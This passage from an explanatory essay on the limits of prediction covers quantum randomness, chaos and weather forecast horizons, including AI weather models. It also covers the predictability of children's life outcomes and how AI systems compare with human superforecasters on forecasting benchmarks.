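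Dropping the first assumption means accepting an influence between distant particles. Several experiments have found that if this influence travels at a finite speed, it must move at least ten thousand times as fast as light. Theorists have proved that an influence with any finite speed would let people send messages faster than light in certain arrangements of three or four particles, but nobody has yet tested this experimentally.

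### Whether extra information could improve the odds

A hidden property might be useful to a predictor even if it did not settle the result. It could, for instance, raise the chance of guessing correctly from 50 to 60 percent. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, ask whether extra information of any kind could do this. They prove that it could not, on three assumptions:

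- Measurement results follow the statistics that quantum theory predicts.
- Experimenters can choose their measurements freely. This means that a choice is uncorrelated with everything except events that a signal from it, travelling no faster than light, could reach.
- Measurements obey the same deterministic law as other quantum processes, if the description includes the measuring apparatus and its surroundings. This needs to hold only briefly and on a microscopic scale.

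They also take the extra information to be something people could read at any time and place.

The central step uses a longer version of Bell's test. Alice and Bob share entangled particles and have *N* measurements each, arranged in a chain that alternates between Alice's and Bob's. Neighbouring measurements nearly always give equal results, but the first and last nearly always give opposite ones.

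Suppose the extra information shows that Alice's first measurement has a 60 percent chance of giving +1. Bob's neighbouring measurement nearly always agrees with it, so its chance of +1 must also be about 60 percent. The same is true of each measurement down the chain, including the last. But the last result is nearly always the opposite of the first, so the first must have about a 40 percent chance of giving +1, which contradicts the 60 percent we assumed.

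The only escape is for the rare mismatches along the chain to add up to the difference. Quantum theory predicts that their probabilities add up to

2*N* sin²(π/4*N*),

which approaches zero as the chain gets longer. A guesser's average success rate cannot exceed 50 percent plus half of this total:

| Measurements available to each person | Total mismatch | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
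| 2 | 0.586 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.123 | 56% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 50.6% |

Alice's first measurement is the same in every row, so its result must be 50/50 no matter what else the guesser knows. Real equipment always adds some mismatches, so experiments can only bring the limit close to 50 percent. Colbeck and Renner use the third assumption to extend the proof from entangled pairs to any system whose quantum state is known as fully as the theory allows. Del Santo and Gisin note that some physicists think this extension needs a further assumption.

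Most of the dispute concerns the second assumption. It rules out theories in which Bob's choice affects the odds of Alice's result once the hidden information is taken into account, even if Bob can choose whatever he likes. *About possible extensions of quantum theory* (2013) accepts that the proof is formally correct but objects that such theories do not deny free choice. Defenders reply that a free choice should be correlated only with what it can cause, which is also how Bell understood the term.

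Leegwater (2016), in *An impossibility theorem for Parameter Independent hidden variable theories*, avoids the argument about freedom by assuming directly that the odds of Alice's result, given all the hidden information, do not depend on Bob's choice. Any added variable that changes the odds, however slightly, must then violate this assumption. If Alice could read such a variable, she could work out from her results what Bob had chosen to measure, so Bob could send her messages faster than light.

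### A deterministic theory with unreachable facts

Bohmian mechanics is deterministic but not local. Louis de Broglie proposed an early version in the 1920s, and David Bohm developed it in the 1950s. In this theory, every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. The wave depends on the whole arrangement of particles, including distant ones. The particles' starting positions determine the results of a Bell test.

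Nobody in a Bohmian world could use the particles' exact positions to predict outcomes better than quantum theory allows. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí, in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, argue that there are limits on what anyone can learn about these positions, and that better technology could not reduce those limits. An observer can locate a particle only by interacting with it, and an interaction that leaves a more precise record also changes the wave that guides the particle. Given everything on record, the particle's position is still as uncertain as quantum theory predicts.

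If Bohmian mechanics is correct, uncertainty about when the atom will decay is epistemic in the sense that there is a fact the predictor does not know, but it is as hard to remove as true randomness. Laplace's imagined intelligence could predict the decay only because Laplace assumed it already knew every particle's position.

One school within this tradition disagrees, holding that the limit is a fact about the matter around us rather than a law. *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019) argues that the limit applies only while particles are in "quantum equilibrium", a state in which their positions have the spread that quantum theory predicts. Anyone who had access to particles outside this equilibrium could learn more than the uncertainty principle allows.

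The choice between these theories makes little difference to a predictor as long as equilibrium holds. The predictor still has the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the atom, whether the decay is truly random or determined by positions that nobody can learn.

People can use quantum uncertainty to generate random bits. *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (2018) describes a Bell test with photons that produced 1,024 of them. The guarantee that the bits are random assumes only general physical principles, such as the ban on signals faster than light, and puts no limit on an adversary's computing power. An adversary with unlimited computing power could, however, find the seed of a pseudorandom generator and predict all its later output.

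### How chaos amplifies small errors

Random events on the scale of atoms usually average out. In a sample of 10²⁰ identical radioactive atoms, half will decay within one half-life, give or take about 5 billion, or one part in ten billion of the expected number. For quantum randomness to affect something large, a process has to amplify it. Geiger counters are designed to do this, and it also happens naturally in chaotic systems.

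A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. For example, one chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Starting from 0.301, it gives 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816, which are still close to the first four values. After eight steps, however, the first sequence is at 0.8 and the second is at 0.056.

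Anyone can do this arithmetic, so a more intelligent forecaster has no advantage. The number of steps a forecaster can predict depends on how precisely they know the starting number. Knowing it to one part in a million allows a forecast of about 20 steps, and knowing it to one part in a billion allows about 30.

The same relation applies to any system in which errors double at a steady rate:

horizon = doubling time × log₂(tolerable error / initial error).

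The formula gives the predictability horizon when the largest error a forecaster will tolerate is the error from quoting the long-run average. For example, if errors in temperature double every two days, a forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and can tolerate 3.2 degrees has five doublings, or ten days.

Better measurement extends the horizon, but the precision required grows exponentially with the time added. With the same doubling time, measurements ten times as precise add 6.6 days, and measurements a million times as precise add about 40. By contrast, the error from mismeasuring a coin's spin grows only in proportion to the time the coin spends in the air.

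The initial error also has a minimum, because the uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its speed at the same time. If each collision between balls on a table multiplies an error in position by ten, an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to a centimetre after eight collisions. After that, the path of an ordinary ball can be as unpredictable as a quantum event.

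### Lorenz's argument for a fixed horizon

According to the formula, forecasters can predict as far ahead as they like if they measure precisely enough. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this is not true of the weather. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains why this argument is more radical than Lorenz's 1963 work on chaos. The 1963 model had only three equations and followed the formula, whereas the 1969 paper dealt with fluids that move on many scales at once.

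Errors in forecasts of a large storm system's position and strength double about every three days. Errors about the clouds within it double faster, and errors about the small eddies within the clouds double faster still. An error about an eddy grows into an error about the cloud, and eventually about the storm.

Palmer illustrates the consequence with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes about 10 kilometres wide and forecasts storm systems seven days ahead. Suppose the observations are perfect, and the only errors come from ignoring whatever happens inside a box. Halving the width of the boxes removes some of these errors, but the ones that remain grow twice as fast. The improvement therefore adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

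7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The table compares this with ordinary chaos, using a doubling time of two days and the same seven-day start:

| Number of halvings | Ordinary chaos, halving the initial error | Lorenz's argument, halving the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 9 days | 10.5 days |
| 3 | 13 days | 13.1 days |
| 10 | 27 days | 14.0 days |
| 100 | 207 days | 14.0 days |

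Lorenz concluded that forecasters could not extend the forecast horizon "by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" unless they reduced it to exactly zero.

The figure of 14 days comes from assuming that each halving doubles the speed of error growth. A seminar presentation from the European weather centre, ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), shows how the real factor depends on the way a fluid's energy is divided between large and small motions. If the energy at wavenumber *k* (the number of waves that fit into a given distance) is proportional to *k*^(−*p*), the time an error takes to spread to motions twice as large is proportional to

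*k*^((*p* − 3)/2).

In three-dimensional turbulence, *p* is 5/3, so each halving of scale multiplies the time by 0.63, and the series adds up to 2.7 times its first term. If *p* is 3, every step takes equally long, so there is no fixed horizon. Whether the weather has a fixed horizon therefore depends on *p*, which meteorologists can measure.

This is also where critics have found fault with Lorenz's paper. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection, that Lorenz combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 energy spectrum.

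Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that in detailed forecasts of two winter storms, the initial errors were greatest at the largest scales. They suggest that such errors may often spoil a regional forecast, even without small-scale errors spreading to larger scales. If they are right, forecasters can still improve before they reach any limit set by eddies.

*Butterfly effects*, in Physics Today, includes a letter replying to Palmer that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between air molecules would damp out such a small disturbance. That may well be right about butterflies, but Lorenz's argument also covers much larger motions, such as those of clouds, that friction does not quickly erase.

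Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow imply a fixed horizon, and he linked the question to the then-unsolved prize problem about those equations. The answer matters less for forecasting than one might expect. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) cites evidence that the effect exists for errors that are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the tiniest eddies. No network of instruments could measure the whole atmosphere that finely. The paper also reports that the effect comes and goes, and that forecasters can predict when it will be strong.

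Forecasters test how predictable the atmosphere is by running a forecast about 50 times from slightly different starting states. If the results stay close together, the atmosphere is in a predictable state, but not if they soon diverge. Because predictability varies in this way, the two-week figure is only an average.

### A ceiling on superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to examine whether a machine with unlimited memory and computing power, but still bound by the laws of physics, would outperform people at everything.

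Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task at which a superintelligence could not do much better than people. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly, including, in their view, many forecasts of chaotic systems. They argue that some initial uncertainty always remains, because instruments have finite precision, no system is perfectly isolated, and heat and quantum effects add noise. Chaos amplifies this uncertainty exponentially, so reducing it extends how far ahead one can forecast only logarithmically.

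Some features of chaotic systems remain predictable. With the doubling rule, nobody can forecast the thousandth number from a measured start, but for almost every starting number, about half of a long sequence lies above one half. A superintelligence might also find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, but it could not recover the details that chaos has made unpredictable.

Even the long-run statistics of a chaotic system are not always predictable. Some chaotic systems can settle into several kinds of behavior depending on how they start. In others, the statistics change unpredictably over time.

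Some large-scale patterns in the atmosphere and ocean remain predictable after detailed weather does not. ECMWF reports that its 2013 system could predict the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a slow pulse of tropical rain and wind, about 27 days ahead. Seasonal forecasts could predict monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño months in advance.

Climate projections can look further ahead because they don't predict the weather on particular days. They estimate how the statistics of weather would change if, for example, greenhouse gases increased. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that the main difficulty then becomes the lack of observations from a future climate. A system that learns only from past weather therefore probably cannot learn how the atmosphere would respond.

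Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others. No one knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty until it affects what a person does, or whether some non-chaotic stage in between stops the amplification. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

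The core argument is sound and applies to any forecaster, however intelligent. But it shows only that there is a limit to prediction. How far ahead that limit lies depends on how quickly errors in the system double and how small the initial error can be made. The argument also applies only to forecasting. Because small disturbances can redirect a chaotic system, an AI that could keep measuring the system and making small, well-aimed corrections might control it without being able to predict it far ahead.

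### Estimates of the limit for weather

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory that forecasts must eventually fail does not specify how quickly they fail. Researchers have had to estimate the limit from models, and their estimates vary.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study led by Jule Charney, in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting today's initial errors to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. When other researchers ran detailed models from almost identical starting states, the differences between runs stopped growing after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

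Zoltan Toth uses a very different method and gets a much higher figure. According to Physics World, he argues that a forecast loses all value once the Sun has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere, which gives a limit of at most 129 days. His argument does not show that any forecasting method could come close to that limit.

### Starting states chosen with knowledge of the future

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would let a model follow the real weather for longer than two weeks. They used a version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, that divides the globe into one-degree squares. GraphCast was trained on weather records from 1979 to 2015.

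They took two starting times for every day of 2020, which makes 732. For each one, they did the following:

1. Run a forecast from the standard estimate of the atmosphere at that time.
2. Compare it with what the weather actually did.
3. Calculate how a small change to each number in the starting state would reduce the error.
4. Make those changes and run the forecast again.

They began with two days of weather and gradually lengthened the period to 14 days, repeating the steps up to 100 times at each stage. At ten days, the average squared error was 86 percent lower than before, so the typical error fell by about 63 percent. The squared error fell by at least 77 percent in each of the 732 forecasts.

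For 61 of the starting times, they extended the period to 32 days. By a common measure of large-scale pressure patterns, those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and still significantly better than the originals at 33 days.

No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting states required knowing what happened afterwards. The results may therefore not show where the true limit lies. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads can always find a launch, within measurement error, that would have produced heads, but this does not show that the toss was predictable.

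The weather result is stronger than that because the 14-day forecasts had to match 56 successive states of the whole globe, and the adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere. On average, the adjustments also made physical sense, since they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. But each starting state contained more than ten million adjustable numbers, so the adjustments could have encoded a lot of information about the later weather.

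Vonich and Hakim checked whether the changes had only corrected errors in the estimates of the atmosphere. They gave the improved starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, which should have benefited about as much as GraphCast if that were true. At four days, squared error was 62 percent lower for GraphCast and 21 percent lower for Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather received only part of the improved information, which explains some of the gap, but a large part of GraphCast's improvement probably came from compensating for its own faults.

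The need for precision also suggests that month-long forecasts would be difficult. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, was not precise enough to optimise forecasts much beyond 14 days. The 32-day forecasts required 64-bit arithmetic because longer periods needed ever finer adjustments, as expected in a chaotic system. No instrument measures wind or humidity to seven digits at every point on the globe.

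Vonich and Hakim think the most natural explanation is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least 30 days and that errors in small eddies have little effect on them. Their results are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. They show that one AI model can follow the real weather for a month from suitable initial conditions. To show that the weather is predictable for a month, researchers would have to find such conditions using only observations made before the month began.

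### Why AI weather models have no butterfly effect

Vonich and Hakim's preferred explanation depends partly on whether AI models represent error growth correctly. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this by making the initial errors a thousand times smaller than usual. The small-scale errors then grew very rapidly in a conventional physics-based model, as Lorenz would have expected, but not in the AI model Pangu-Weather.

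*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer AI models that forecast probabilities and found the same weakness. Errors in these models spread from small scales to large ones, but the models fail to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this with a simplified model of the atmosphere, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design, some on only the slow variables and some on both kinds, at longer or shorter intervals.

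The networks trained on the least detailed data forecast the slow variables well and had no butterfly effect. Those trained on complete data developed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. In the least detailed case, errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the real system.

Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its four versions step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with the 24-hour version but only 2.0 days with the 1-hour version, in which small errors grew much faster. Some of this decline may come from the 1-hour version taking 24 times as many steps, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that the 1-hour version produces small-scale motions that hardly exist in its training data, and they do not claim that it reproduces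 the real butterfly effect.

They found further evidence by training AI models to run backwards and predict past weather. A physics-based model fails at this almost at once, because friction and mixing erase information about the past, and reversing them makes tiny errors grow very quickly. The AI model could predict 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible atmosphere than the real one.

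These results explain how leaving out detail can improve a forecast. An AI model can learn the average effect of clouds on a storm system without representing each cloud, and so avoids the fast-growing errors that come with representing clouds individually. The results also mean that nobody can measure how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted by slightly disturbing an AI model and watching its forecasts diverge, because the model's atmosphere is smoother than the real one.

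AI weather models learn to forecast from about 40 years of records. Before these models existed, researchers had calculated that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. That calculation assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today, so it did not rule out methods that need less data. Neural networks learn general relations that apply even to days unlike any on record.

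### How far forecasts reach now

A single AI forecast of large-scale pressure patterns is useful for a little over nine days. Probabilistic forecasts remain useful for longer because they do not have to pick one outcome. Beucler and colleagues report that AI models now rival the best physics-based ones up to about two weeks ahead and have recently begun to do so at about a month. At that range, a forecast might give a warm week a higher probability than usual, but not identify which day will be warmest.

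The AI models still depend on conventional models for most of their training data and usually for their starting states. They can also do worse than conventional models on record-breaking extremes, which by definition are missing from the training data.

The gap between nine days and the estimates of 15 to 20 suggests that single forecasts could still improve by a week or more. An AI far more intelligent than any person could probably achieve some of that improvement with today's observations, by combining them better and making fewer errors in the forecast itself. But the 15-day estimate assumes initial errors ten times smaller than today's, and some of today's errors exist because no instrument was there to take a reading.

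## How predictable human lives and world events are

Meteorologists can use equations for the atmosphere to estimate how quickly their forecast errors will grow, but nobody has comparable equations for a child's life or a government. To find out how predictable human affairs are, researchers usually ask many people or programs to forecast the same outcomes and see how well the best ones do. The outcomes must be at least as predictable as the best score suggests, but a later entrant might do better.

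### The Fragile Families Challenge

One study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. By the time the children were 9, researchers had recorded 12,942 features of their lives, including family income, the parents' relationship and teachers' reports on behavior and schoolwork.

The researchers then turned the study into a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues reported the results in 2020 in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The organisers gave the data to 160 teams and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's average grade in English, history, mathematics and science, on a scale from 1 to 4. The teams could train their models on 2,121 cases, and the organisers kept back another 1,591 for the final test.

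They scored the predictions with *R*², which compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every child:

*R*² = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error from always predicting the average).

A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The best score for grades was 0.19. If children's grades typically differ from the average by 0.70 points, a model with that score is typically wrong by 0.63 points. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, a model with an *R*² of 0.19 removes only about 0.15 bits of uncertainty. The best score for material hardship was similar, and the other four outcomes were harder to predict.

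Salganik and colleagues found that the best models were only slightly better than a simple benchmark with four predictors. The size of an error depended much more on the family than on the method. Very different methods failed on the same children, which suggests that the survey lacked the information needed to predict their outcomes. But the teams all learned from the same few thousand children, and they may all have missed something, as computer scientists did with 3SUM.

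### Charles and the basement

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. Each family's main interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual grades.

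A boy with the pseudonym Charles attended an online school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could supervise him. The model predicted an average grade of 3.15. In the one term the survey happened to ask about, Charles worked in the basement, often played video games, and averaged 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

Lundberg and colleagues describe Charles's move to the basement as a "consequential intervening event", meaning one that happened after the last survey used for prediction. It is one of three sources of irreducible error that they identify:

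| Source of error | Example from the interviews | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Later events | Charles moved to the basement | Neither thinking nor better data from before the event |
| Unmeasured features | An elderly neighbour got a girl ready for school every morning | Better data |
| Coarse measurement | A girl who fought with her mother could only choose "not very close" | Better data |

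Thinking harder about the survey answers would not remove any of these errors. A perfect reasoner with the data from age 9 might have known how many boys like Charles would have a bad term, but not that Charles would have one in the term that counted. Some later events are more foreseeable. Another child's grades fell after her father died unexpectedly, but medical records might have shown that he was at higher risk.

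The interviews cannot show how much of the total error comes from each source, because the researchers picked unusual cases and it is easy to find a cause for a bad grade once you know the grade. Many children whose grades matched the prediction may have had similar experiences, such as spending a term in a basement. Lundberg and colleagues write only that such events "may have caused" the surprising outcomes.

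### What a better learner could still gain

Better reasoning could reduce the rest of the error, which Lundberg and colleagues call learning error. Learning error is the sum of approximation error and estimation error.

Learning error is probably large here. If each of the 12,942 features had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert narrowed the features to 1,000 and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the model would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate from data on 2,121 children.

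Surveying more children reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Recording more features of each child can reduce irreducible error by revealing differences between children who previously looked identical, but it increases learning error because the model has more to learn. A survey that added questions about neighbours and basements might therefore produce worse predictions unless it also included more families.

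Knowledge from outside the survey could make up for having too few cases. Someone who understood how children develop would know which of the 500,500 numbers to ignore. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that anyone has this knowledge and doubt that anyone ever will. They base this on what human experts know today, so their doubt is weak evidence about a much more intelligent AI. Such an AI could draw on thousands of other studies and might predict grades considerably better from the same answers. We can't tell from the contest how much better, because nobody knows how the remaining 81 percent of the squared error divides between learning error and irreducible error.

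### Whether anyone can know the ceiling

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling life outcomes "unpredictable" on this evidence. They argue that an outcome that is hard to predict from one set of information might be easy to predict from another. They trace prediction error to four sources: an imperfect model, imperfect measurement of the outcome, missing or badly measured features, and true randomness. Research can reduce the error from the first three, but nobody can measure the error from randomness while any of the others remain, so nobody can know that a forecast is as accurate as possible.

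The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Lundberg and colleagues also define irreducible error relative to a fixed set of features, and say that changing the task can reduce it. But readers who see the word "irreducible" may forget this condition, and Yan and Rahal worry that policymakers will then give up on predictions that could help prevent bad outcomes.

Their main point is correct. A better forecast can show that an estimate of the ceiling was too low, but failed forecasts can't show that the estimate was right. However, an information set also needs a cutoff date. If it can include anything that happens before the outcome, Charles's grades were easy to predict, because someone could have looked in the basement. That would not have helped a forecaster who had to predict them when Charles was 9.

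Predictability also depends on the question asked. Yan and Rahal point out that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. Whether a person will have a child is also easier to predict than when they will have one.

### Essays, genes and registers

Several studies have tried richer information sets. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used a British study of people born in a single week of 1958. At age 11 they had written short essays, averaging about 250 words, on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Their teachers had assessed them at the same age, and many later gave blood samples for genetic analysis. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into a list of 1,536 numbers, added several hundred measures of vocabulary and style, and trained other programs to predict how much education the writer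 had completed by 33:

| Information used | *R*² for education at 33 |
|---|---|
| Parents' education | 0.12 |
| Family background, as in a social survey | 0.19 |
| Genes | 0.19 |
| Essay | 0.26 |
| Teacher's assessment | 0.29 |
| Essay, teacher's assessment and genes | 0.38 |

Within the British data, the survey-style model scored an *R*² of 0.19 and the combined one 0.38, which is evidence that richer records help. The best score for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge was also half of 0.38, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the outcomes differ. Final education reflects many years of schooling, whereas one bad term could lower the recent grades reported in the American survey. The American data also included teachers' reports and test scores, so the extra kinds of information in the British data cannot explain the whole difference.

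Part of the gain came from better computational analysis of old data. The children wrote the essays around 1969, when researchers had no practical way to extract so much information from thousands of them. Across the traits that Wolfram studied, the full analysis of an essay often predicted five to ten times as much of the variation as the essay's length alone.

The same essays, assessments and genes predicted general cognitive ability at age 11 with an *R*² of 0.70. That is close to how well a good intelligence test predicts a person's score on a second attempt. But the children wrote the essays at the same age, so this is more like measuring an ability than forecasting it. Predictions of emotional problems were very poor, with an *R*² of 0.03 from the essays and 0.08 from teachers.

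In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues published life2vec, a model trained on official Danish records of jobs, income and health, which cover far more people than any survey. The model treats the events of a life much as a language model treats the words of a text. They used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. In a test group where half the people had died, its predictions were correct about 78 percent of the time, which removes roughly 0.24 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether each person died.

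That result is less useful for predicting individual deaths than it sounds. Suppose 2 percent of a population will die within four years, and a model correctly classifies 78 percent of those who die and 78 percent of those who survive. Out of 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 156 of the 200 who die, but wrongly flag 2,156 who survive. Only about 1 in 15 of the people it flagged would die. A life insurer could still use such a model to set prices, because insurers need accurate averages for groups rather than certainty about any one customer.

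### AI systems against expert forecasters

World events are harder to study this way because most happen only once. Researchers instead ask forecasters for probabilities on many different questions and score their answers. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

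ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses this measure to compare AI systems with superforecasters. These are people with exceptional forecasting records, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues first identified in a tournament that began in 2011. According to Epoch AI, programs generate the test's "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and records of armed conflict, and its "market" questions come from forecasting sites where people bet on events or estimate their chances. ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty because not everyone answers the same questions.

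AI systems have caught up quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected parity for November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions. It searches for recent news, splits each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models.

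Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and updating little. They normally work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate. The institute acknowledges that comparing forecasts from different years becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

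Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions at the same time. Its questions cover events a few weeks or months ahead, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals and compares them with the combined forecasts of the ten best AI systems, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

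100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it).

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The last column below translates each average score into the probability that the bots would have given to the right answer if the professionals had given it 80 percent:

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
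| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1. The professionals' lead was far too small to be statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points, so the bots could really have been somewhat ahead or behind. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring.

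The spring results also differed by type of question. The bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and −5.0 on multiple-choice questions, but were 3.5 points ahead when forecasting a number. There were only 9 multiple-choice and 21 numerical questions, so these differences may be due to luck.

Forecasters have noticed the change. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August 2026 he wrote that they were close, and that bots held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus tournament. (He has been working with an AI forecasting company.)

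### How much room is left above people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people are already close to the best possible performance in some fields, because the remaining error is irreducible. Forecasting is one of their two examples. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams that use simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Narayanan was also one of the many co-authors of the Fragile Families paper.

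The prediction has held so far. AI systems have roughly matched the best human forecasters, and there is no good evidence that they have surpassed them. But this is only weak evidence of a ceiling on forecasting accuracy, because AI systems have only just reached this level. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best human forecasters were still ahead and that AI would catch up in about six months. If AI keeps improving at other tasks for several years while its forecasts stay at human level, Narayanan and Kapoor's view will look much stronger.

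Market prices provide some support for them. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current price on market questions, and Dominus (2026) checked whether any of them could beat it. As of August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price. None clearly did better, once Dominus allowed for the chance that a few of so many would get lucky. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

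An entrant can also do well just by copying the market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. It also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would mean that forecasts can be more accurate than market prices. Its main example is a cut in September 2025, which superforecasters gave a 100 percent chance and the market about 92 percent. One such case proves little, because if the market's forecast was well calibrated, anyone who rounded it up to 100 would look better 92 percent of the time and be badly wrong the rest.

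There is a mathematical reason to think that neither people nor AI systems have reached the ceiling. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of *p* and *q*. The Brier score of their average forecast is always lower than the average of their two scores, by

(*p* − *q*)² / 4.

If professionals say 60 percent and bots say 80 percent, for example, a forecast of 70 percent beats their average score by 0.01, whether or not the event happens. Metaculus's logarithmic score also rewards averaging. Two groups that are equally accurate overall but often disagree could therefore both improve by averaging their forecasts. In the spring results, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This shows that the two groups did disagree, and that each must have missed something the other used.

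That argument shows that forecasts can improve, but not by how much, which depends heavily on the questions. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions as about 0.039, and the best AI's as 0.059. A calibrated forecaster who gave every event a chance of either 4 or 96 percent would expect to score 0.038. Even a perfect forecaster could improve very little on forecasts that confident and accurate.

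Forecasts can probably improve more on questions that few people have studied, or that need information from thousands of scattered documents. Earlier experts could also have improved more than they may have realised, since superforecasters beat other forecasters with the same public information. Nobody has comparable results for AI forecasts several years ahead, because most tournament questions cover the next few months. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about many questions with active markets, but the evidence does not support extending their claim to world events in general.

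### Forecasts that change what they predict

People, unlike the weather, can react to forecasts about themselves. If a model had warned Charles's mother that his grades were about to collapse, she might have moved him back upstairs, which would have made the forecast wrong.

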